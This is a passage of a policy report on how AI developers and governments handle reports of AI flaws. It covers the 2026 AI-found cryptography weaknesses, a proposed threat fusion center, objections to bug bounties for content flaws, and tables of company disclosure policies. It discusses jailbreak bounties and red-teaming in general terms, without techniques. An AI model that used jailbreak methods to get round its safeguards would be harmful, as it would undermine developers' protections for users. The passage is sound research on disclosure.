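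A company can stop voluntary reporting whenever it loses interest, but in this case the cooperation outlasted the change of president and the legal duty did not. Both 2024 proposals called for an act of Congress, which would be harder to undo than voluntary cooperation or the earlier legal duty.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

By 2026, some developers had discovered that AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it.

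Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. These first results were safe to publish because neither attack affected any system in use.

Other findings did affect systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

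The two companies told the public that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the vulnerable methods, describe the attacks or give exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

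On December 2, the National Security Agency, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

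A separate NSA notice, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, but readers had to infer this.

VandeHei (2026) reports in the news article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the NSA and CAISI since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If this is accurate, they were warning the government both that certain encryption methods had weaknesses and that AI models were becoming able to exploit them. A conventional vulnerability report would have covered only the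 weaknesses.

The administration asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that all three had stopped, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI and demanding a first look at any significant findings.

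This broadly resembles what O'Brien and colleagues had imagined. Developers found something alarming before release, told the government privately, and agreed with it on what to announce. But neither side had published criteria or a deadline to follow, and there was apparently no coordinator outside the agencies with a stake in the outcome.

### Warning everyone without helping attackers

The defenders in this case included almost everyone who runs a computer network. A vendor can prepare a software patch in secret, but nobody can secretly persuade every bank, hospital and website to replace its cryptography. The agencies therefore had to warn the public before the weaknesses were fixed, and they tried to explain what to do without helping attackers find those weaknesses.

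Keeping the discovery secret went only moderately well. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how specialists relied on inference and rumor to work out what had been found. The head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of methods that protect most of the web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA wanted its contractors to drop and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers may use that word for an attack that is still impractical.

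If Valsorda is right, the official guidance gave attackers a strong hint and left ordinary administrators confused. NIST, the US standards agency, did little to help. In its only statement, as Soghoian summarizes it, the agency expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods, but named no algorithms. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

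Soghoian's main practical worry is that panicked organizations will rush the change and knock important systems offline. A prioritized list of methods to replace, with dates, would have reduced that risk without giving skilled attackers much help, since they were already reading the NSA's guidance. Publishing the attack techniques, however, would help attackers much more than it would help a hospital's IT department.

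### Will governments use what they learn?

The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive systems, but it also breaks other countries' codes. These jobs conflict when a company reports a weakness in cryptography to the NSA, because the report may also help the agency break codes.

Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew, which nobody without access to classified information can say. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, for at least two years and had used it, which the NSA denied. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Kraprayoon and colleagues list it as an existing part of a warning system. Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

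The risk that an intelligence agency will keep a warning secret is a good reason for developers to be careful about whom they warn, but a weak reason to warn no one. If developers say nothing, defenders remain uninformed, and an intelligence agency may still discover the capability on its own. Telling a civilian agency at the same time as the NSA makes it harder for one office to keep the information secret.

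A deadline for public disclosure would help more. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the end of the embargo gives a slow vendor a reason to act. O'Brien and colleagues would give defenders as much time as possible and set no date for the secrecy to end. For some capabilities, such as designing a pathogen, the details should perhaps never be public. But a developer could tell the government that it will announce the existence of a danger after, say, six months, while withholding the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they set such a deadline.

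Secrecy also leaves other countries exposed. People everywhere use much the same cryptography, but Anthropic and OpenAI mention consulting only the US government about what to reveal. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. A Brazilian bank, for example, had to wait for the public announcement on December 2 unless someone warned it privately. If a laboratory elsewhere had made the same discovery in September, the bank could have been defenseless for months.

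Apollo's network of safety institutes would partly address this, because each institute would alert any other that could keep the information secure. That condition may exclude the countries least able to make such discoveries on their own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing through existing intelligence alliances or with individual countries. A government that hopes to exploit a weakness abroad has little reason to use either route, so foreign governments can't safely rely on Washington to warn them.

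### The case for a fusion center

Companies have their own reasons to distrust the government. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged a model called Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave defenders controlled access first, much as the 2024 proposal recommends. But on June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to take down both Mythos and Fable, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow. It restored access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government.

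In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, blames the affair on the two sides having no shared facts and making up the rules as they went. In July 2026, she proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, which would differ from the 2024 clearinghouse mainly in sending information both ways. Companies would report what their models could do and how suspicious users behaved. In return, staff with security clearances would receive classified intelligence about what hostile groups were trying to do, which they need to design realistic tests.

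Hersman would start with biological threats. Cyberattacks are common, and the industry already has ways to share information about them. But biological attacks are rare, so companies have few past cases to learn from, and most of the useful intelligence is secret.

The law gives companies further reasons to keep quiet. Hersman notes that a laboratory which sends the government a finding about weapons may violate export controls, so silence can be safer. O'Brien and colleagues also found that someone who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties for receiving them, and that a chemist may have to break the law to check whether a model's recipe for an illegal drug works. Exemptions for good-faith reporting would fix much of this, but Congress would probably have to write them.

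To win companies' trust, Hersman wants a firewall that stops officials from using shared information for punishment or law enforcement, and would keep the center out of foreign spying. The firewall would be hard to maintain, because the government can hardly agree not to act when a company reports that its model can help almost anyone build a biological weapon. A narrower promise would be more believable, one that lets officials restrict a dangerous model but not fine the company for reporting it.

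The center would also be closed to most people who find problems. Only US citizens could normally get the necessary clearances, and Hersman doesn't describe a route for independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues do describe one, and they also want developers to accept reports from these researchers and to have staff who can recognize a dangerous capability and pass the report on.

Outsiders also would not know how officials used their influence. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei says the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime", but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart. A fusion center could make such reviews more orderly without making them more visible. It could at least publish how many warnings it received,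 how long agencies took to respond, and how often the government delayed or blocked a model, none of which would help anyone build a weapon.

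## Why do some developers and security practitioners oppose broad reporting?

Developers who oppose broad reporting mostly object to treating reports of biased or dangerous answers like reports of security vulnerabilities. Few would say they don't want to know about such answers. A company can receive a report without paying for it, and can pay for it without letting anyone publish it, so a good argument against one step may be a poor argument against the others.

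| Objection | What it mainly opposes | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Content problems aren't discrete bugs | Paying | Statements by companies, without figures on repairs |
| Too many reports would arrive | Receiving and paying | Good figures, but for software vulnerabilities |
| Harm is a value judgment | Receiving | Examples of disagreement |
| Security work would suffer | Receiving | Accounts of overloaded teams, none about AI flaws |
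| Reports create legal liability | Receiving | Legal argument |
| Reports help attackers | Publishing | Reported cases of misuse |

### Are content problems too big for a bounty?

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. According to the rules quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

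Google gave a similar explanation in October 2025, when it launched a bounty for its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google did not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the program is meant to attract reports of security and abuse problems and reward them promptly. Google also argued that fixing content problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a phrase that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote in their case for a jailbreak clearinghouse.

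Google wants people to report these problems through the feedback buttons in its products. According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), the buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

A bounty program needs a way to decide whether a report is valid, what it is worth and when the problem is fixed. If a hacker finds a web page that reveals other customers' orders, an engineer can confirm it in minutes and close the report after repairing the page. If a tester shows that a hiring model favors men, the developer may need statisticians, lawyers and people who understand hiring, and retraining the model could make it less fair to another group. A hundred people could also each submit one biased answer and expect to be paid for reporting the same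 tendency.

Some supporters of flaw reporting accept part of this objection. An Axios article included Sven Cattell's complaint that one-off reports miss the underlying cause. The article's example of a report with little value was a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks a model into sharing data. Cattell's solution was to ask for better evidence, which is the approach of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

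Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the repairs must take so long. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But they give no success rates, and Kotsovinos and Flynn don't say how long retraining takes, so it is hard to judge who is right. The 2023 ChatGPT leak gives each side some support, since OpenAI blocked the prompt within months but did not fix the underlying memorization. A few examples are more likely to help against jailbreaks that share a recognizable trick than against bias or flattery, which can appear in answers to almost any question.

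Developers have nevertheless paid for reports of some content problems. OpenAI kept its 2025 biology bounty manageable by naming one model, setting ten questions and defining success in advance. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts instead of one. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that work on a fixed set of biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. These contests show that a content problem can be discrete enough for a bounty if the company writes the test first. However, they can't reward people for finding problems the company never thought to test for, such as HomeHelp's confusion about spoons.

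OpenAI went somewhat further with its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It will consider paying for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The program's rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, exclude rewards for "requests for general product improvements". The limit is sensible, but it favors flaws that are easy to fix over those that do the most harm. The pharmacist could suggest that HomeHelp refer all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in dialect might have no such simple fix to suggest.

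Google's reasons for not paying bounties are stronger than its case for feedback buttons. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer as offensive or unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgment and could not track their reports. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, but it warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee action. Google's argument against bounties doesn't rule out an unpaid form that records the same technical details as the buttons, accepts evidence and gives the reporter a reference number.

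### Would the reports swamp triage teams?

This objection has the best data behind it. Much of the data comes from curl, a free file-transfer tool with roughly 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed accounts of the security reports the project receives.

In mid-2025, curl was getting about two reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by a language model, and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The team therefore had to read 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, which would take 30 to 240 hours. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since Stenberg says only some reports take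 hours, but some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Its maintainers said payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. They still welcomed valid reports.

By April, slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the curl team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have helped, but curl had also changed reporting platforms and reporters were using AI more effectively, so it is unclear how much the bounty's end contributed to the improvement.

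The number of reports kept rising even without a bounty. In late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, which Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Most were long, detailed and of high quality. Stenberg spent almost every day checking claims, writing patches and advisories, and corresponding with researchers, and worried about the team's health. Filtering out bad reports would not have solved this, because good reports also take a lot of work.

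Companies that run bounties have had similar trouble. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks in early 2026, almost entirely because of low-quality reports, according to its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. Bugcrowd's explanation is that AI made convincing reports easy to write but not easy to check. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, estimates in *Needle problem?* (2026) that useful reports and noise both increased about tenfold. He also rejects the idea that companies can fix triage just by hiring more people.

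Some programs have stopped paying as a result. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which used pooled donations to reward people who found vulnerabilities in open-source software. HackerOne said the balance between finding problems and being able to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause left the software project Node.js without money for rewards, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, but the project kept accepting reports.

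Large companies are struggling with poor reports too. Google stopped taking AI-generated submissions to its open-source bounty program in March 2026, and the program was frozen by the time Garland (2026) published *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. Leong (2026) writes in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that a flood of poor reports to Apple hid a macOS flaw worth $200,000.

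### Do these figures apply to AI flaws?

All these figures concern software vulnerabilities. Reports of AI flaws could be even more numerous, because anyone who uses a chatbot can get a bad answer and report it without knowing how to program. Someone can also change a few words in a prompt and report much the same flaw again. Checking a claim about how often a model fails may require hundreds of answers and someone qualified to grade them.

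Large AI developers, however, have far more money and staff than curl, and they can rerun reported prompts automatically. Duplicate reports are also more useful for AI flaws than for ordinary bugs. An engineer usually learns little from a second report of the same coding error, but if 40 parents independently report wrong doses, HomeHelp learns that the mistake is common and affects real families. It could not conclude this from 40 reports sent by one person's AI agent, so it would need a way to check whether reports were independent.

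Developers' own figures would settle much of this, but the few available don't measure workload. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports and that recent payouts averaged $250. These figures could mean that the products were fairly robust, few people took part or OpenAI interpreted its rules strictly. They don't show how many reports staff had to read to find those six.

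One of curl's figures slightly supports a wider scope. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received during part of 2026 described what the team considered "just a bug". Adding the 15% to 16% that were vulnerabilities suggests that more than half of the reports described something worth fixing. A broader program could send the ordinary bugs to the right engineers instead of counting them as failures, as a vulnerability-only program would, but someone would still have to read and sort the reports.

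Longpre and colleagues respond to concerns about the volume of reports by proposing that companies accept reports broadly and sort them early. They argue that companies that accept every kind of flaw turn away fewer real problems at the start, but must ask for more structured information. FLARE-AI's opening questions can sort honest reports, but they rely on the reporter's own answers, so they can't stop someone from submitting many false reports.

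*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests having a language model grade submissions. Suppose HomeHelp receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine, and its grader correctly classifies 90% of both the genuine and the bad reports. The grader would discard 855 of the 950 bad reports and keep 45 of the 50 genuine ones. Staff would read 140 reports instead of 1,000, but they would miss five real flaws. That might be acceptable if all five concerned clumsy wording, but not if one concerned a dangerous dose. HomeHelp could reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of the discarded reports and read every report that mentions physical harm.

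Bugcrowd now bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports, limits how often poor performers can submit, and requires identity checks for its managed bounty programs. It describes the aim as "accountability, not anonymity at scale". These measures make sense where payments attract spam, but they conflict with the anonymous reporting that FLARE-AI allows. An employee who notices a flaw at work, or a tester who may have broken a company's terms of service, has good reasons to stay anonymous. One compromise would be to check identities before paying anyone but accept a limited number of anonymous, unpaid reports.

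Some other controls look less promising. Stenberg found that lowering a reporter's reputation score had little effect on newcomers, who could open another account. Others had suggested charging a fee and refunding it for good reports, which Stenberg thought would reduce the number of reports but be hostile for an open project. A fee would be worse for AI flaws, since few members of the public would pay to tell a company that its chatbot had given them bad advice.

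### Who decides what is harmful?

Security engineers know how to check whether someone can read, change or block something they shouldn't, but they have no special training in judging whether a joke is demeaning or an answer about abortion is balanced. If they have to rule on such reports, they may end up deciding what a chatbot can say to millions of people who disagree with one another.

The companies mostly imply this objection in their public statements. Kotsovinos and Flynn, for example, assign content problems to AI safety teams rather than to the people who run the bounty. Longpre and colleagues, who favor broad reporting, say more explicitly that others may dispute their view of what counts as a flaw.

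But developers can't avoid these decisions by refusing reports. They already make such decisions when they write usage policies and train models to follow them, and without reports they have less information to go on. The people who receive a report also don't have to judge it themselves. OpenAI lets its safety and security bounty teams pass reports to each other. HomeHelp could similarly send dosing questions to a pharmacist and privacy questions to a lawyer.

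Security teams make disputed judgments too. In May 2026, curl's team received the results of a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the team investigated for several hours, then accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings. The team used the documentation much as a reviewer might use a model card to decide whether a model's behavior is a flaw.

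The comparison is limited because curl's team could settle its disagreement with the AI by checking the code and its documentation. A wrong dose can similarly be checked against the label on the bottle. But no document can settle whether a chatbot's account of a war is fair to both sides. The objection is therefore much stronger for political and cultural disputes than for most medical, legal or factual errors.

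A developer also has a stake in such disputes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their standards for rating jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. A similar process could work for other flaws if the standards were clear enough, which developers could test by giving the same reports to several reviewers and measuring how often they agreed.

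### Would security work suffer?

Opponents argue that reports of stolen passwords could be harder to spot in a queue that also includes complaints about rude poems. A company could also advertise that it had fixed 900 flaws when most were trivial and a serious security hole remained open. If both kinds of problem count as flaws, customers can't tell from the total whether they are safer.

Google's bounty staff defend a narrower program on practical grounds. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, presented at DEF CON in 2026, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo describe a program focused on security vulnerabilities and specific kinds of abuse. They say Google has learned to structure it so that product teams get information they can act on. NVIDIA also wants to keep security records useful, so it argues against giving CVE numbers to models. Under both arguments, companies can still handle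 other flaws elsewhere.

Other security practitioners want a broader system. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Ilona Cohen and Dane Sherrets argue that companies can adapt vulnerability programs to AI flaws because these programs have already encouraged cooperation and quick repairs. Both work for HackerOne, whose business is running such programs, and both helped write the 2025 call for flaw reporting. Their experience is relevant, but HackerOne would also gain customers if more companies paid for flaw reports.

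The dispute doesn't divide neatly between developers and researchers. Two people from CERT and one from Google helped write FLARE-AI. The security professionals whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not ask them to exclude non-security flaws, as far as the published summary shows. They stressed that the system should work with CVE and CWE, which would let a security team pick out the reports it needs.

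Curl's experience shows that a surge of reports can crowd out other work. Stenberg writes that security reports take priority over everything else in the project, so they displaced ordinary development. Opponents of broad reporting have a different concern, that reports of other flaws would displace security work, but none of these accounts shows that happening.

Separate queues would reduce the danger if they had separate staff. If the same engineers handled both, reports of biased answers would still take time away from fixing security holes. OpenAI has run a security bounty since 2023 and added the public safety bounty in 2026, so it could test how much this matters. It could publish how long it took to fix vulnerabilities before and after adding the safety bounty, along with the number of staff and reports.

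### Do written reports create legal liability?

A company that has received a written warning about a problem can't easily claim that it didn't know. If the pharmacist reports the wrong dose in November and a child becomes ill in December, the parents' lawyer will ask what HomeHelp did in between. A broad reporting system would create many more such warnings, including some about flaws that nobody can fix quickly.

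Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear such lawsuits. They note that legal scholars warned of the problem as early as 2024, and that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI retreated from this position after public criticism. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company had ignored a report because of it. xAI sent only an automatic reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report, but that could have been because of legal caution or because nobody read the inbox.

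Staying silent also gives a company little legal protection, because the reporter still has a copy of the email and can publish it or give it to a court. Many software companies invite vulnerability reports despite facing a similar problem, because they would rather learn about a weakness before an attacker uses it. But a broad program needs enough staff to respond, since a company that invites reports and leaves them unread may be in a worse position than one that never invited them.

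Refusing broad reports shifts some of the legal risk to people who find flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that testing a model for harmful answers can violate its developer's usage policy. If the company excludes jailbreaks from its security program, the program's safe harbor may not protect the tester. A company could extend that protection to careful testing of other flaws without offering to pay for reports of them.

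Legal risk does justify refusing the evidence itself when a report concerns child sexual abuse material, as FLARE-AI does.

### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to use jailbreaks to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Publishing a working jailbreak for such purposes before the developer fixed it could make those attacks easier. This is a strong argument against immediate publication, but also for a private channel where people can report the jailbreak.

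Some companies want secrecy to last much longer. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons bars participants from disclosing even resolved ones without the company's consent, and OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. In 2023, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told TechTarget that the disclosure ban in OpenAI's original rules was "shortsighted" and that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when payment isn't guaranteed. She also thought the public should hear about problems that a company decides not to fix.

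Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep dangerous answers and complete prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They warn that strict confidentiality agreements can backfire, because researchers who refuse to sign may post their jailbreaks online instead. Their evidence includes critical comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, such as one person's remark that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments show why people might not take part, but they don't show how many decline.

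Anthropic has shown that a less restrictive arrangement is possible, at least for cyberattacks. Its program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing and requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Biological weapons may justify stricter limits on publication, but Anthropic could still let researchers say that a jailbreak existed and when it was fixed.

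Secrecy also offers less protection when attackers can find the same problems themselves. Stenberg notes that criminals can use the same AI tools as researchers to look for vulnerabilities before overworked maintainers fix them.

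## How far have developers changed their policies?

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbots' answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some reports of such flaws, but neither has adopted everything Longpre and Appel asked for in March 2025.

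### What the 2025 proposal asks for

The proposal makes six main requests of developers:

- A dedicated channel. Reporters should be able to stay in touch with staff who are reproducing and fixing the flaw. Longpre and Appel don't think an email address is enough.
- A broad scope that includes safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones.
- Anonymous reports.
- Rules of engagement, which tell testers what they may and may not do.
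- A safe harbor. If there is no evidence that a tester broke the rules, the company should promise not to sue. Stanford HAI adds that the researchers also want protection from punitive account bans.
- Bounties for more than security flaws.

Two further rights matter to anyone who finds a flaw that affects several companies: to publish it eventually, and to tell the other developers.

### Where six developers stand

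The table shows each company's policy as of December 2026, with the date of the latest evidence. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mostly from the companies' own terms. Those for Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from other researchers' accounts and are less certain. A dash means that these accounts don't settle the point, not that the company refuses.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | SpaceXAI |
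|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest evidence | July 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Channel for non-security flaws | Yes | Email; a form for cyber jailbreaks | Feedback buttons | – | – | Email |
| Broad scope | Partly | By email only | Security and some abuse | Some attacks on models | No jailbreaks or content | By email only |
| Anonymous reports | No | Yes | No | – | – | – |
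| Rules for testers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Safe harbor | Yes, within scope | Yes, within scope | – | – | – | – |
| Bounties beyond security | Some | By application | Some abuse | – | Not for content | No |
| Right to publish | Once agreed; not biology | Once agreed; weapons only with consent | Yes, for vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Right to tell other developers | Unclear for biology | Yes; unclear for weapons | – | – | – | – |

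The entries on anonymity come from the survey by Longpre and colleagues, which ended in January 2026. "Partly" in the row on rules means the company lists AI products people may test.

Several of the positive entries are conditional. In the bounty policy it published in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it decides, "in our sole determination", was a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Longpre and Appel wanted the promise to hold unless there was evidence of a violation. Anthropic also doesn't mention account bans. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of the policy's scope. Anthropic invites people to email it about them, but anyone who does can't be sure that the safe harbor applies.

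OpenAI has offered safe harbor since its first bounty. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI would deny it to anyone who used threats or extortion. According to SecurityWeek, the newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so the safe harbor probably extends to safety testing within its scope. The safety bounty mostly covers agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, and people evading account restrictions, and it excludes jailbreaks.

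Developers also limit when researchers can publish. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers who want to disclose a vulnerability, but they must wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. In 2023 OpenAI aimed to authorize publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Its November 2025 vulnerability policy has no such target. OpenAI now asks researchers to keep the vulnerability confidential until there is a fix and then agree on a publication date.

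Anthropic is unusually clear that researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but they need its permission before telling a third party about the vulnerability in its own systems. A researcher could therefore warn Google about a flaw in Gemini, but apparently couldn't add that Claude had it too. This would hamper a Disclosure Coordination Center, which needs to know about every affected system.

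One small rule in Anthropic's policy resembles the DEF CON experiment. The company may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, even if it doesn't change the product.

The practical effect of these differences depends on the flaw. If the pharmacist had found her teaspoon mistake in Claude, she could email Anthropic, but the public bounty would not pay her. If she had found it in ChatGPT, OpenAI might consider a reward because the mistake could directly hurt a child and has a fairly specific fix. If she had found it in Gemini, she could use the feedback buttons.

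### What changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have made the clearest changes:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public security bounty, with the content of answers out of scope | Also private, temporary bounties for biological risks | Also a public safety bounty; the biology bounty is permanent but still private |
| Anthropic | Invite-only bounty for universal jailbreaks | Also a second jailbreak bounty, for safeguards not yet released, and a written safe harbor for security research | Also a public security bounty and an open, unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks |

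The other companies have changed their policies less. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

Some of the features Longpre and Appel asked for already existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on February 14, 2025, a month before their proposal, contained the safe harbor, the support for coordinated publication and a separate address for jailbreaks. Anthropic also asked anyone who found a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company.

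### The wider industry

In the largest study of these policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods took 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' websites for disclosure policies and found 168 documents. Some were detailed bounty rules, while others were little more than a contact address.

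The researchers divided the policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. They then classified every passage about AI in the 48 policies that mentioned it. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed. To track changes, they compared archived versions of the policies going back to 2018.

They found that 36% of the companies had no public way to report a vulnerability. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact. Just 18% mentioned AI problems at all. Among those that did, acceptance depended heavily on the type of problem:

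| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its internal details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Many policies name only a few types of problem, so the percentages that Piao and colleagues calculate rest on small counts and could easily shift. Even so, companies clearly tend to accept reports of AI problems that resemble familiar security holes or threaten the companies' own property, and they often reject reports of bad answers. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned content safety, which the policies cover least consistently.

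Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in almost every other respect, probably because they came from companies with more experience of outside reports, so the difference doesn't mean that companies added safe harbors for AI testers.

Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

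Piao and colleagues class nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, as "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reporting. The label is based on how clearly a company explains its rules and how much help it gives testers, so an active supporter can exclude whole categories of flaws, as Google and Meta do with jailbreaks. Microsoft made the most AI-related changes of any company, mainly to its rewards, and publishes a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities. Because the study examined written policies, it can't show how many reports companies answered or how many flaws they fixed.

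### Secrecy in the biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or similar weapons, but under strict confidentiality terms. OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, followed by others for GPT-5 that August and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Each required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered even their communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

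In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA and look for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety questions. The change deals with one complaint, that such programs lasted only a month or two, but participants still can't speak freely. Under the terms of the earlier bounties, participants could hardly complain in public about why OpenAI had rejected their reports.

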